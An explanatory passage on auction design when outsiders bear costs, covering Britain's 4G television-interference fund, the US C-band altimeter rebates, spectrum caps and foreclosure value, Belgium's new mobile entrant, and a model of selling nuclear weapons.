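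The last numbered step prevents the zero prices in Ausubel and Milgrom's example, where two bidders each offered $2 billion for one licence, beat a rival's $2 billion offer for the pair, and paid nothing. In a combinatorial clock auction, the two winners must together pay at least the $2 billion that the loser offered, so they pay $1 billion each.

The higher prices give bidders a reason to bid below their true values. In this example, as long as the other single bidder still offers $2 billion, each winner pays half of its own bid, so it could offer $1 billion instead of $2 billion and win the same licence for $500 million. If both winners try this, they may offer so little that the bidder for the pair beats them.

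Companies can also bid only on their own packages, a restriction Kasberger noted in some spectrum auctions, so an operator cannot offer less for a block of frequencies if a particular rival wins the block beside it. The adjusted prices protect the seller and the losing bidders, but they still don't account for interference with television viewers' reception.

### Britain's 4G television fund

Television channels in Britain went up to 790 MHz, and the new mobile band began at 791 MHz. Before the sale, *Technical analysis of interference from mobile network base stations*, by the communications regulator Ofcom, modelled the effect of the new masts on television. Butterworth reported in *Ofcom moves to protect Freeview interference from 4G mobile devices* that Ofcom had at one point estimated that dealing with the interference would cost £100 million. More than 10 million homes were expected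 to have no television except Freeview, the free service that comes through an aerial.

In February 2012 the government announced a £180 million fund that the winners of the 800 MHz licences would have to pay for. Ofcom confirmed the amount in a consultation that month and set aside about £20 million of it for extra help to vulnerable viewers, such as installing equipment. Other households would receive a filter for their television. If it didn't work, the fund would offer them another way to receive television.

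EE, O2, Three and Vodafone paid for a single company, Digital Mobile Spectrum Ltd, to run the scheme under the name at800. The company explained that this was how the operators met an obligation in their licences. BT, the fifth winner, held no 800 MHz frequencies and did not contribute.

The estimates of how many homes would need help changed several times.

| Date | What the figure measures | Homes |
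|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Could lose Freeview | 760,000 |
| July 2012 | Could suffer some interference | 2.3 million |
| July 2012 | Would receive support | 900,000 |
| June 2013 | Forecast to lose Freeview | About 90,000 |
| 2017 | Confirmed cases expected by the end of the roll-out | 25,000–36,000 |

The February 2012 figure comes from MarkJ's *UK Establishes £180m Fund to Fix 4G Mobile Broadband Interference Woes* (2012). The July figures come from a letter by the communications minister, Ed Vaizey, quoted in ISPreview's *Vouchers to Help 900000 UK Homes Fix TV Loss* (2012). ISPreview's *at800 TV Predict Just 90k UK Homes to Lose TV* (2013) reported the much lower forecast a year later. The final range, which is less than 0.2% of homes with terrestrial television, comes from Ofcom's *Coexistence of new services in the 700 MHz band* (2017).

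An early test had already suggested that the forecasts were too high. At800 switched on 4G masts near about 22,000 homes and expected 120 homes to have problems with TV reception. According to Digital TV News' *Fewer problems than forecast with TV reception during UK 4G test*, 4G caused problems in only 15 homes, all of which had signal amplifiers.

The 2012 forecast of 760,000 homes was 21 to 30 times the number of confirmed cases that Ofcom later expected. Part of the difference arises because At800 sent filters to some households before they complained, which would have prevented some cases. Other viewers may have put up with a poor picture or fixed it themselves. But these homes would have to number more than 700,000 to explain the whole difference, so the forecast was probably far too high.

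A small number of cases should have left much of the fund unspent. At £1,000 a case, for example, 36,000 cases would have cost £36 million, a fifth of the total, excluding overheads such as engineers' visits to homes where 4G was not the cause. Ofcom planned for the licence holders to share whatever remained when the scheme closed, and asked in its consultation how they should divide it.

How operators share the fund's savings affects how much care each one takes. Suppose an operator can spend £60 on a better filter for a mast and save the fund £100 in repairs. It will buy the filter if it gets back the full £100, but not if four operators share the savings equally, because it then gets back only £25. A shared fund can therefore repair the harm without giving each operator enough reason to prevent it.

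Billing each operator for the cases it caused would avoid this, but someone would have to determine the cause of each case. The Oversight Board (2017), which monitored at800, reported that auditors had checked 3,845 of more than 66,000 engineer visits and changed the diagnosis in 293. The engineer had wrongly blamed 4G in 217 of these and wrongly ruled it out in the other 76. Individual bills would still have been possible with an error rate of about 8%, but operators would have had reason to dispute them.

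### Aircraft altimeters and the C-band

The American dispute concerns aircraft. A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a weak signal off the ground, using frequencies from 4,200 to 4,400 MHz. Satellites used the C-band, just below this range, without causing trouble because their signals were also weak. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reassigned the lower part of the C-band, from 3,700 to 3,980 MHz, to mobile services, whose signals are far more powerful. It sold the licences in a clock auction, not a VCG mechanism, and winners paid the final clock prices. As in Britain, though, the bids reflected what the frequencies were worth to mobile companies.

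The nearest mobile signals were 220 MHz from the altimeters' frequencies, a far wider gap than British television had, but some altimeters were still vulnerable. The Federal Aviation Administration's safety rule, *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), explains that interference may cause an altimeter to give a false height or none at all. Automatic systems could make a dangerous manoeuvre just before landing, or fail to warn that the ground was close, and the pilot might not notice in time.

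The FAA responded by barring certain operations that needed altimeter data wherever official notices warned of 5G interference (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes*, 2023). Many operators also had to modify or replace their altimeters. The FCC's 2020 rules required the auction winners to reimburse satellite companies and others who had to move to new frequencies, but gave the aviation industry no claim on the winners for flight limits or refits.

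The mobile companies also lost some use of the spectrum they had bought. For more than a year, they delayed some masts near airports and kept others below full power. All 21 licence holders later agreed to limit their signals until January 2028. Bidders in later auctions therefore have a reason to care about interference, since it can prevent them from transmitting at the full power their licences allow.

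The next auction will bring mobile signals much closer to the frequencies that altimeters use. In July 2026, the FCC decided to sell the frequencies from 3,980 to 4,140 MHz, which leaves a gap of 60 MHz below the altimeters' band. The sale will offer 3,248 licences (FCC, 2026), and winners will be able to start service in the 75 largest markets in December 2030. This time the FCC has made payments to aircraft owners a condition of the licences, according to its *Upper C-band (3.98-4.2 GHz)* (2026).

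The FAA requires large airliners, including foreign ones, to have radio altimeters that withstand the new signals by 30 December 2030. Most other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Sets Radio Altimeter Upgrade Deadlines*, reports an estimated cost per unit of $80,000 to $120,000 for aeroplanes and $40,000 for helicopters. Most commercial airliners carry two or three units. About 58,000 units need replacing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Airline Rebates Could Reach $5.7 Billion After Upper C-Band Auction* (2026).

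| Cost of refitting civil aircraft | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebates to American owners and operators | $3.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Left to foreign operators | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $4.8 billion | $7.1 billion |

Foreign airlines must meet the same standard without a rebate. *International Airlines Seek Rebates for Gear Upgrades Tied to FCC Auction Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reported that their trade body, the International Air Transport Association, sued the FCC over this at the end of August 2026. The foreign airlines' losses are as real as those of their American competitors, and a welfare total that omitted them would understate the cost of the sale by a fifth.

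The altimeter rule was published on 31 July, and GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration* gives its effective date as 29 September 2026. The FCC settled the auction procedures in November, with bidding to start on 27 April 2027, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. The law requires the sale to end by 4 July.

The FCC has not yet set the size of the rebates. *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency has proposed fixed amounts based on the type of aircraft, the number of altimeters and the difficulty of the work, and that comments were due by 16 November. A fixed rebate gives owners a reason to find a cheap refit, because they keep the difference and cannot raise the payment by submitting a larger bill. Some will receive more than they spend and others less. While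 the FCC is still choosing the amounts, owners as a group also have a reason to overstate their costs.

The rebates cover only equipment and installation. Mobile service can begin almost four years before the smaller aircraft must have new altimeters, and the FAA may restrict flights by those that still have old ones. A charter company that cancels flights in fog while waiting for its refit could receive a full rebate for the refit but nothing for the cancelled flights.

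The size of the danger is also somewhat uncertain. One commenter on the FAA's proposal argued that no systematic interference had occurred and that the existing restrictions kept flights safe without new equipment. But the safe record is weak evidence that old altimeters could cope with full-power signals, because the restrictions were meant to keep them from being exposed to such signals.

### Who pays for the refits

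Mobile companies opposed the rebates and the aviation industry supported them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July*. But the mobile companies can lower their bids to allow for the cost. The FCC generally divides such costs among winners in proportion to their winning bids. If the charge came to 10% of the bids, a company willing to spend $110 million in total would bid $100 million. If every bidder lowers its bid this way, the price falls and the government bears most of the cost through lower revenue.

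A charge in proportion to bids also does not vary with the interference a winner causes. Winners pay at the same rate whether their frequencies are next to the guard band or 140 MHz further down, and whether they put their masts beside an airport or in a desert, so an operator cannot reduce its share by choosing safer sites.

Once anyone can use the new band at full power, almost every altimeter has to change, so the refits cost about the same whichever companies win. In the notation of the pollution case, D(a) is nearly equal for every outcome *a* except leaving the frequencies unsold. Subtracting D(a) from declared welfare would therefore rarely change the winners, but it could show that the sale was not worth holding. The FCC expects the payments for satellites and altimeters together to be well below even a low estimate of the auction's proceeds, which suggests that the sale is worth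 holding.

The FAA's cost analysis of its own rule assumes that, without the new altimeters, the auction would receive no bids, because companies would not trust the government to let them use the frequencies. Some companies might still have bid a low price and taken the risk. But outsiders' losses can affect an auction indirectly when bidders expect a regulator to step in afterwards.

### Limits, repairs and prices

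A limit on power, location or frequency removes outcomes from the auction. A VCG mechanism remains truthful under such a limit as long as the regulator fixes the set of permitted outcomes before the bidding, because the proof of truthfulness works for any set of outcomes. The limit is equivalent to a cost term that is infinite for every forbidden outcome and zero for every permitted one. It can therefore forbid a use that is worth more than the harm it does, and it assigns no cost to harm that stays within the limit.

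A repair duty lets an operator use the spectrum but requires it to fix the interference it causes. A price on interference instead charges the operator for whatever harm remains and lets it decide whether repairs are worthwhile. Neither the British nor the American scheme includes such a price.

Suppose an operator's masts harm nobody at low power, but the operator would gain £3 million from running them at full power in each of three places.

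| Place | Gain from full power | Harm without repairs | Cost of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | £3 million | £0.5 million | £1 million |
| Town | £3 million | £5 million | £1 million |
| Valley | £3 million | £2 million | £4 million |

Full power is worthwhile in all three places if somebody repairs the harm in the town. With no rule, the operator uses full power everywhere and repairs nothing. With a limit that allows only low power, it forgoes £9 million. A duty to repair the harm works well in the town, but on the farmland it wastes money because repairs cost more than the harm, and in the valley it stops the operator from using full power.

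| Rule | Gain in total welfare |
|---|---|
| Low power everywhere | £0 |
| No rule | £1.5 million |
| Duty to repair all harm | £4.0 million |
| Price equal to the remaining harm | £5.5 million |

A more precise limit could allow full power on the farmland and in the valley but not in the town. That would gain £3.5 million, though it would still forbid a use worth £2 million in the town after the cost of repairs. Regulators can draw some such distinctions. For example, At800 expected little trouble for London viewers who used the Crystal Palace transmitter, because its television signal was strong and relatively far in frequency from 4G.

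The price does best here because the regulator in the example knows the harm in each place. In practice, that harm can be hard to predict. In Britain, a charge based on the 2012 forecast would have been many times too high, and might have led operators to use weaker signals or fewer masts unnecessarily. With a repair duty, the regulator did not need a good forecast, since the final bill depended on how many viewers turned out to need help. The duty also protected the viewers. Under the price, people in the valley would still suffer £2 million of harm unless the regulator passed the money on to them.

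A repair duty still does not cover harm outside its terms. At800 was meant to help viewers who relied on Freeview, which helps explain why Vaizey expected only 900,000 of 2.3 million households to receive support. Many homes with satellite or cable used Freeview on a second set, and losing the picture on that set was also a harm, though a small one.

The case for limits is much stronger for altimeters. Suppose full power near an airport is worth £3 million but has a 1% chance of causing a crash that costs £1 billion. The expected harm is £10 million, which is more than full power is worth. A charge after the event might not deter a company that would go bankrupt before paying it, and no repair can undo a crash. So the FCC kept strict limits alongside the rebates. On one of the two measures it allows, it cut the power that C-band masts may leak into the altimeter band to about 1/2,000 of the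 2020 level.

Strict limits can also prevent worthwhile uses of spectrum. Mobile companies wanted the FCC to sell 180 MHz of the upper C-band instead of 160. The FCC chose the smaller amount to leave room for satellites and to keep mobile signals away from altimeters. If the extra 20 MHz was worth more to the mobile companies than the losses it would have caused everyone else, the limit blocked a worthwhile use. The auction cannot show whether it did, because nobody can bid on frequencies that are not for sale.

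### When licensees disturb one another

Interference between winning bidders is easier to price because the companies that suffer it are in the auction. If the rules let them report their losses, VCG accounts for those losses in both the allocation of licenses and the prices.

VCG depends on each firm knowing its own losses. A firm may need information that its rivals hold, for instance about future regulation or how well new equipment will filter signals. VCG then fails even in the sale of a single licence. Suppose the licence is worth 100 to firm A and 80 to firm B if the market turns out well, and 50 to A and 30 to B if it turns out badly. Only A knows that the market will be good. If A reports this truthfully, the organiser puts B's value at 80 and charges A 80. If A says the market will be bad, the organiser lowers B's value to 30, and A pays only 30. The proof that firms will report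 truthfully fails here because it requires that a firm's report not change the price it pays for the same licence.

In *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities*, Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023) propose a two-stage mechanism for this problem. Each firm receives a private signal, which is evidence about the uncertain state of the world.

1. Each firm reports its signal and receives a reward that depends on how well the report fits the other firms' reports. The organiser uses all the reports to work out how likely each state is, and publishes these probabilities.
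2. Each firm reports what every licence would be worth to it in each state, and how much it would lose from the other firms' use of their licences. The organiser averages these figures using the published probabilities, chooses the assignment with the highest expected total, and charges VCG prices.

The first stage works because the firms' signals are related. Suppose there are two firms whose signals agree 80% of the time, and the organiser pays a bonus whenever their reports agree. If B is honest, A has an 80% chance of the bonus when it tells the truth and a 20% chance when it lies. Lying therefore costs A 60% of the bonus. To outweigh a gain of 50 from a lie, the bonus must be more than 83. Daddario and colleagues use a more general formula, called a spherical scoring rule, which also works when some signals are more common than others:

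ξᵢ = δ × P(b₋ᵢ | bᵢ) / ‖P(· | bᵢ)‖

Here bᵢ is the signal firm *i* reports, and b₋ᵢ is the set of signals the others report. P(b₋ᵢ | bᵢ) is the probability of the others' signals if *i*'s report is true. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squares of all these probabilities. It stops a firm from gaining by claiming a signal that only makes the others' reports look more predictable. The organiser sets δ high enough to outweigh the most a firm could gain by lying.

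Once the signals are public, no firm has private evidence that would change another's valuation. The second stage is then an ordinary VCG problem, in which honest reporting is a best choice whatever the others report. The guarantee for the first stage is weaker, as the bonus example shows. If B always reported good news, A would collect the bonus every time by also reporting good news, whatever its own signal.

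The rewards can be expensive. In the example, two honest firms would each expect a reward of about 67, and the organiser might pay out more than it earned from the licences. Daddario and colleagues prove that the total reward shrinks towards zero as the numbers of firms and licences grow, provided that the firms' signals are independent once the state is known. With many firms, one signal hardly changes the published probabilities, so a firm gains little by lying and a tiny reward keeps it honest.

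The organiser must also know how the signals relate to the state and to one another. A regulator selling frequencies for a new technology may have no past data for estimating these relationships. Daddario and colleagues assume that a firm without a licence suffers no interference, so they leave out interference to viewers, airlines, and operators that lose the auction but still have customers in the next band.

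## Mobile licences: caps that protect consumers

Spectrum auctions can also harm phone customers who suffer no interference, because the allocation affects how strongly mobile operators compete. An operator bids according to the extra profit it expects from a licence. Some of that profit may come from better service, and some from higher prices if a rival lacks the frequencies to compete. A VCG mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total bids, which is the one that gives the industry the most expected profit. Customers do not bid, so any loss to them from higher prices is part of the outside cost, D(a).

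### Using spectrum and keeping it from rivals

The *Ex Parte Submission of the United States Department of Justice* (2013) separates two reasons for wanting spectrum. "Use value" is the profit a company makes by using the frequencies. "Foreclosure value" is the profit it protects by keeping them from competitors. A company's bid reflects the sum of the two.

Suppose an established operator would earn £60 million from a licence, but would lose £50 million on its existing business if a challenger won the licence. The established operator will bid up to £110 million. The challenger has no existing business to protect and would earn £90 million from the licence. The established operator wins and pays £90 million. It pays more than it earns from the licence, but is still £20 million better off than if it had lost.

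VCG has maximised the bidders' combined profit here, because the industry gains £60 million if the established operator wins and only £40 million if the challenger does. But if the established operator would have lost the £50 million by cutting its prices, its customers would have gained the same amount. Including their gain, total welfare would have been £90 million if the challenger had won, which is £30 million more than the auction achieved.

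*Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2000) finds the same motive when competing manufacturers bid for a patent. If a firm expects the seller to keep the patent unless the firm wins, it bids only what the patent would earn it. If it expects its rival to win otherwise, it adds the profit it would lose to that rival.

According to the US Department of Justice, foreclosure value can be very high where a few companies dominate and charge well above the cost of serving one more customer. Such a company may even buy spectrum and leave it unused.

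### When customers lose nothing

Kasberger worked out when this kind of bidding harms customers. In his model, a VCG auction divides a fixed supply of licences among firms that already serve the market. More licences lower a firm's marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A mobile operator with more spectrum, for example, can carry the same traffic with fewer masts.

After the auction, each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price settles at the level at which customers buy the total. Economists call this Cournot competition. It suits an industry whose firms build capacity first and set prices later. If P is the price, Q the total quantity, qᵢ firm *i*'s output and cᵢ its marginal cost, the firm's most profitable output satisfies

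P(Q) + P′(Q)qᵢ = cᵢ

Here P′(Q) is the change in price when total output rises by one unit. Adding this equation across all *n* firms gives

nP(Q) + P′(Q)Q = Σcᵢ

Total output therefore depends on the sum of the firms' marginal costs, not on how that sum is divided among them. Customers care only about total output, because it determines the price.

If each extra licence cuts marginal cost by the same amount, the sum of the firms' marginal costs is the same whoever wins. Suppose three firms each have a marginal cost of 10, the licences can cut costs by 3 in total, and the price is 30 − Q, where Q is the firms' total output.

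| Who wins the licences | Marginal costs | Outputs | Price | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 7, 10, 10 | 7.25, 4.25, 4.25 | 14.25 | 88.7 |
| All three equally | 9, 9, 9 | 5.25, 5.25, 5.25 | 14.25 | 82.7 |

VCG gives one firm everything. That firm supplies 2 units more than it would under an equal division and each rival supplies 1 unit less, so total output and the price stay the same. The firms together gain 6 and nobody else loses, so the most unequal division is also the best for total welfare. This depends on the losing firms staying in business, because the winner would be a monopolist if they closed.

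The linear case also keeps bidding simple. A firm's profit depends only on its own share, so it can put one value on each share and bid that value, and no other bid does better. Kasberger proves that, with three or more firms, this is the only case in which every firm bidding on shares has a best bid whatever the others do.

### When the winner's gain costs customers more

Each additional block of spectrum probably saves an operator less than the one before, rather than cutting costs in this steady way. Kasberger cites an engineering model with this pattern by Jon Peha, a former chief technologist at the FCC. In that case, dividing the licences equally among similar firms gives the lowest sum of marginal costs, and so the lowest price, while giving them all to one firm is worst for customers.

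Kasberger illustrates this with two identical firms. A firm's marginal cost is log 2 − log(1 + x), where *x* is its share of the licences. This cost is 0.693 with no licences, 0.288 with half and zero with all, so the first half of the licences reduces it more than the second. The market price is *s*(4 log 2 − Q), where *s* is the size of the market and *Q* is the total quantity sold. When *s* is larger, customers will pay more for any given quantity. The table shows the results when *s* is 3. Consumer surplus is what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

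| | One firm wins everything | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of marginal costs | 0.693 | 0.575 |
| Total output | 1.771 | 1.784 |
| Price | 3.004 | 2.964 |
| Industry profit | 4.787 | 4.776 |
| Consumer surplus | 4.707 | 4.776 |
| Total welfare | 9.493 | 9.553 |

VCG gives one firm everything because that raises industry profit by 0.010 compared with an even split. Customers lose 0.070, so total welfare falls by 0.060. The winner earns 0.619 more, mostly by taking business from its rival, which earns 0.609 less.

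The loss is only about 0.6% of total welfare, and the price is 1.3% higher. These numbers are invented, so they don't measure how much real customers lose, but they show that an auction can produce the worst division for customers even when the industry gains very little from it.

At a market size of 4, VCG chooses the even split, which gives the industry 6.483 instead of 6.473. The choice changes at a market size of about 3.42. In a larger market, a firm's costs have less effect on how much it supplies, so the industry gains little by favouring one firm and more by keeping total costs down, which also benefits customers.

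Foreclosure value tips the smaller market towards a single winner. In the next table, use value is what a firm would gain from a share of the licences if nobody held the rest. Foreclosure value is the remainder of its bid, which it offers to stop its rival from winning everything.

| Share | Use value | Foreclosure value | Full bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.482 | 0.126 | 0.609 |
| All | 0.854 | 0.374 | 1.228 |

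Two bids for half add up to 1.218, allowing for rounding, which is slightly less than one bid for everything. If the firms bid only their use values, two bids for half would total 0.965, compared with 0.854 for the whole, and the even split would win.

The prediction is less certain with three or more firms and diminishing returns. A firm that wins a third of the licences then cares how its rivals divide the rest, but it can bid only on its own share. Kasberger shows that the auction can still settle on the division with the highest industry profit, and that no other stable pattern of bidding is better for every firm. In the pattern he constructs, each winner bids a very large sum for its intended share, bids nothing for any other, and pays zero. Other patterns are possible, so firms may not reach this one.

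### How a cap changes the result

A cap limits the share of licences that one firm can win. It rules out some allocations before the bidding starts, as a limit on transmission power does. The table shows its effect in Kasberger's two-firm example.

| Market size | Cap | Division | Industry profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 100–0 | 4.787 | 4.707 |
| 3 | 60% | 60–40 | 4.777 | 4.774 |
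| 3.4 | None | 100–0 | 5.460 | 5.389 |
| 3.4 | 90% | 50–50 | 5.459 | 5.459 |
| 4 | None | 50–50 | 6.483 | 6.483 |

In the smallest market, one firm wins as much as the cap allows. A 60% cap recovers about 96% of the total welfare that the uncapped auction lost.

At a market size of 3.4, a cap of 90% produces an even split, although neither firm comes near the limit. Industry profit is highest when one firm has everything, falls as the division becomes less extreme, and rises again to a second, slightly lower peak at the even split. The cap rules out the extreme divisions, which leaves the second peak as the most profitable choice. Any cap between 50% and about 91% has the same effect. A regulator therefore can't conclude that a cap was unnecessary just because no bidder reached it.

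This range makes a cap easier to set than a cost term. To subtract customers' losses from the bids, the regulator would have to estimate demand and every firm's costs. A cap can work with much rougher knowledge, as long as the market is large enough and the firms are similar. If one firm's initial marginal cost is 0.694 instead of 0.693, the second peak moves to a 55–45 split. A suitable cap then still helps customers but does not give them their best result.

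Caps can also do harm. In the linear example with three firms, a cap of one-third would cost the industry 6 without lowering the price.

Caps can also reduce the government's revenue. In the two-firm market of size 3, the uncapped winner pays 1.228, the amount its rival would have paid for everything. Under a 60% cap, the larger winner pays 0.238, because its presence only reduces its rival's share from 60% to 40%. The smaller winner pays nothing. The lost revenue is not itself a welfare loss, since the firms keep the money. But if replacing each unit through taxes cost the public an extra 0.25, as in the earlier pollution example, replacing the lost 0.99 would cost an extra 0.25 or so, several times the cap's benefit of 0.057. A minimum price for the licences could recover some of the money.

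Advocates of efficient auctions often give revenue less weight. R Street Institute's *The Airwaves Are Going on Sale Again*, written before the upcoming US sale of C-band frequencies, argues that an auction serves consumers best by making wireless markets more efficient rather than by raising as much money as possible.

### Set-asides for newcomers

A set-aside reserves some licences for a particular kind of bidder, usually a new or small company. Kasberger adds a new firm to his model that can operate only if it wins a minimum share. Customers are best off when the new firm enters and all the firms receive equal shares. The industry earns more if the new firm stays out, so an unrestricted VCG auction does not choose the equal division.

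Reserving the minimum share gets the newcomer into the market. If the market is large enough, adding a suitable cap then produces the equal division. A tight cap can sometimes achieve both without a reserved share. For example, with three established firms and a newcomer that needs 10% of the licences to operate, a cap of 30% per firm leaves the newcomer enough.

In the model, the newcomer always takes the reserved licences because they are free and guarantee it a profit. A real company also has to build a network and find customers. Austria reserved two of its six 800 MHz blocks for a potential entrant in 2013. Kasberger warns that set-asides and caps like those in the Austrian auction may fail to attract a new entrant. He cites Marcoux (2022), which found that policies to encourage competition often fail to attract new operators or keep them in business.

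### Whether the highest bidder serves customers best

Ofcom has long favoured auctions because it considers them "the best means of identifying the highest value user". In a 2017 statement quoted by Kasberger, it argued that whoever values spectrum most is usually the most likely to provide "the services consumers most want".

The argument works well when bids reflect use value. An operator that can attract more customers with a block of spectrum, or serve them at lower cost, will usually pay more for it. Foreclosure value weakens the argument, because it raises a bid without improving anyone's service.

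Ofcom's *Award of the 700 MHz and 3.6-3.8 GHz spectrum bands* (2020) separates "intrinsic" from "strategic" value, much as the Department of Justice does, and says bids based on strategic value generally harm consumers. It adds that such bids can be expensive. In the first example, the established operator would not outbid a challenger that could earn £115 million from the licence. Keeping spectrum from a rival also achieves little if the rival can add capacity by building more masts.

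Ofcom also accepts that the bidder with the highest intrinsic value can weaken competition by winning. Customers may then get a better network but pay more for it, and the net effect could be positive or negative. *When do auctions ensure the welfare‐maximizing allocation of scarce inputs?* (Mayo and Sappington, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which two firms compete on price and customers differ in which firm they prefer. In that model, giving the licence to the firm whose profit would rise most does not always maximise total welfare.

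The smaller bidder should not always win. In 2013 the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, criticised the Department of Justice for wanting auction rules that favoured Sprint and T-Mobile, then the smaller national operators. It argued that an auction should be judged by the bidders' relative use values, and that foreclosure value alone did not justify helping the smaller companies. The objection is fair, because if the established operator in the first example had a use value of £95 million, it would be the right winner however much it also wanted to keep the challenger out.

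The disagreement is therefore largely about who can make better use of the spectrum. The Department of Justice would normally expect the leading firms' rivals to do so, unless compelling evidence showed that the leaders were using their existing spectrum efficiently and still lacked capacity. An auction cannot settle this, because each bid combines the two kinds of value in one number.

### Britain's caps

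In October 2015, Ofcom planned to sell frequencies at 2.3 and 3.4 GHz without caps, according to its *Public Sector Spectrum Release (PSSR)* (2015). Three months later, the competition authority allowed BT to buy EE, which gave the combined company 45% of Britain's usable mobile spectrum. Ofcom's *Award of the 2.3 and 3.4 GHz spectrum bands* (2016) warned that this share could reach 49% if BT/EE won all the 2.3 GHz frequencies. It noted that an operator with a large share might bid more because winning would weaken competition, rather than because it would use the spectrum better.

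Ofcom settled on two caps in 2017. Critical Comms' *UK to auction 190 MHz in two bands* reports that one limited each operator to 255 MHz of immediately usable spectrum, and the other to 340 MHz in total. BT/EE already held 255 MHz, so it could not bid in the 2.3 GHz band and could win at most 85 MHz in the 3.4 GHz band. Three, the smallest network, wanted more protection. ISPreview quotes its chief executive, Dave Dyson, calling the proposal "a kick in the teeth for all consumers".

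In the 2018 auction, O2 won all the 2.3 GHz spectrum for £206 million, while BT/EE won 40 MHz at 3.4 GHz, according to TelecomTV's *Results of principal stage of auction for mobile airwaves*. The first cap clearly restricted BT/EE, though nobody can know whether BT/EE would have outbid O2 without it. BT/EE finished 45 MHz below the second cap. Kasberger's model shows that such a cap could still have affected the result, but BT/EE may not have wanted more spectrum at that price.

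For the next auction, Ofcom limited each operator to 416 MHz, or 37% of all mobile spectrum. Without a cap, BT/EE's share could have reached 44%. Operators' views of the cap broadly matched their interests: BT/EE, which the cap restricted most, called it unnecessary, while O2, which it did not restrict, eventually said it was too loose.

Ofcom did not try to equalise the operators' holdings. The operator Three had relatively little spectrum but, together with BT/EE, carried the largest share of mobile data, which suggests that a small holding does not stop a company from competing. A tighter cap could also have kept spectrum from the company best able to use it. Delay also harms the public. *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies* points out that auction designers often ignore what the public loses while frequencies stand idle for months or years.

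A cap on what companies can win in an auction does not stop them from merging later. Ofcom designed its caps when Britain had four national networks, and said that consumers needed at least four credible networks. Vodafone and Three have since merged. Ofcom (2025) reported that the three remaining networks had agreed to pay a combined £39 million for 5,400 MHz of very high frequencies. The low price is weak evidence that competition has fallen, because these frequencies are mainly useful in crowded places such as stadiums.

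In the United States, regulators abandoned overall spectrum caps, and the telecoms industry became more concentrated over the same period. Kasberger suggests that lenient caps and set-asides may help explain such trends, but mergers and the high cost of building networks could also be responsible.

### What a fourth operator did to Belgian prices

Belgium offers more direct evidence of what a newcomer can do. Its 2022 auction raised €1.2 billion and allowed the Romanian company DIGI to become the country's fourth mobile operator, according to Belga News Agency's *Auction of Belgian 5G licences brings in €1.2 billion*. DIGI entered through a joint venture with Citymesh, one of the winning bidders. In December 2024 it launched a plan with unlimited calls and 15 GB of data for €5 a month.

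DIGI's rivals responded within weeks. Orange's budget brand, hey!, cut the price of its cheapest plan and added unlimited calls. Proximus and Telenet offered more data through their own budget brands at no extra cost. A *comparative study on the prices of telecom services in Belgium* (2025) by BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator, found that by October 2025 the cheapest plans for people using up to 20 GB a month cost €7 less than a year earlier, after adjustment for purchasing power. The study left out DIGI's own prices because the company had less than 5% of the market, so the fall came from its rivals' prices.

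The €7 fall comes from a comparison of only those plans with at least 1,000 minutes of calls and 200 texts, and it occurred because hey!'s improved plan now met BIPT's standard. Someone who made few calls may have saved less. The cheapest plans for 30 to 100 GB did not change in price, and prices at the companies' main brands stayed about the same or rose slightly. In Germany, the cheapest plans for 50 to 100 GB fell by €15 to €18 when existing operators' budget brands began to offer them, so prices can also fall sharply without a new network.

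Some of the effect has already faded. Hey! no longer sells its €5 plan, and DIGI now charges extra for calls to other networks. DIGI had about 91,000 mobile customers at the end of 2025, fewer than one per hundred people in Belgium. It gained 13,000 in the last quarter, down from 16,000 in the previous quarter, according to Belga News Agency's *Digi Belgium ends 2025 with 91,000 mobile customers*.

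DIGI's small size shows that a newcomer can affect prices before it wins many customers, but also that it may not survive. The Brussels Times' *Belgian households face the highest prices for phone and internet services* explains why few foreign companies have tried to enter the market. A newcomer must either build its own network or rent capacity from the companies it hopes to undercut, which charge so much that it would struggle to offer lower prices.

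## Selling nuclear weapons: letting threatened parties bid on who wins

The parties that fear an arms sale may be a handful of governments with money to spend. A seller could easily invite them to bid, whereas the millions of phone customers affected by a spectrum auction cannot each take part. If these governments bid, VCG can take their losses into account, provided that each bidder can put a value on every possible winner.

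### Ukraine's missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, cite an estimate that a working arsenal would cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year. Several countries, some in the Middle East, wanted such weapons or the material to make them. The United States and Russia had no use for Ukraine's old missiles but did not want anyone else to get them.

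Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and began to dismantle its arsenal. The United States first paid Ukraine $175 million, then in 1994 gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards the dismantling and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled debts of about $900 million. In a similar bargain, China promised not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, and the United States agreed to lift an embargo on satellite exports to China.

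Nobody held an auction in either case, and part of the money covered the cost of dismantling. Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their model adds an economic element to Ukraine's strategy. They wanted to explain why two countries would pay a seller for goods that neither received.

### A sale with three countries

In their model, a seller owns one object. Buyer *i* would gain πᵢ from having it, and buyer *j* would lose αᵢⱼ if *i* had it. Everyone gets zero if the seller keeps it. A country may therefore dread one neighbour's getting a weapon and barely mind another's. A sale to *i* produces total welfare of

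πᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ αᵢⱼ

Suppose country A values a weapon at 10, but B and C would each lose 8 if A had it. B values it at 6 and would harm nobody by owning it. C has no use for it.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the weapon | 10 | −8 | −8 | −6 |
| B gets it | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
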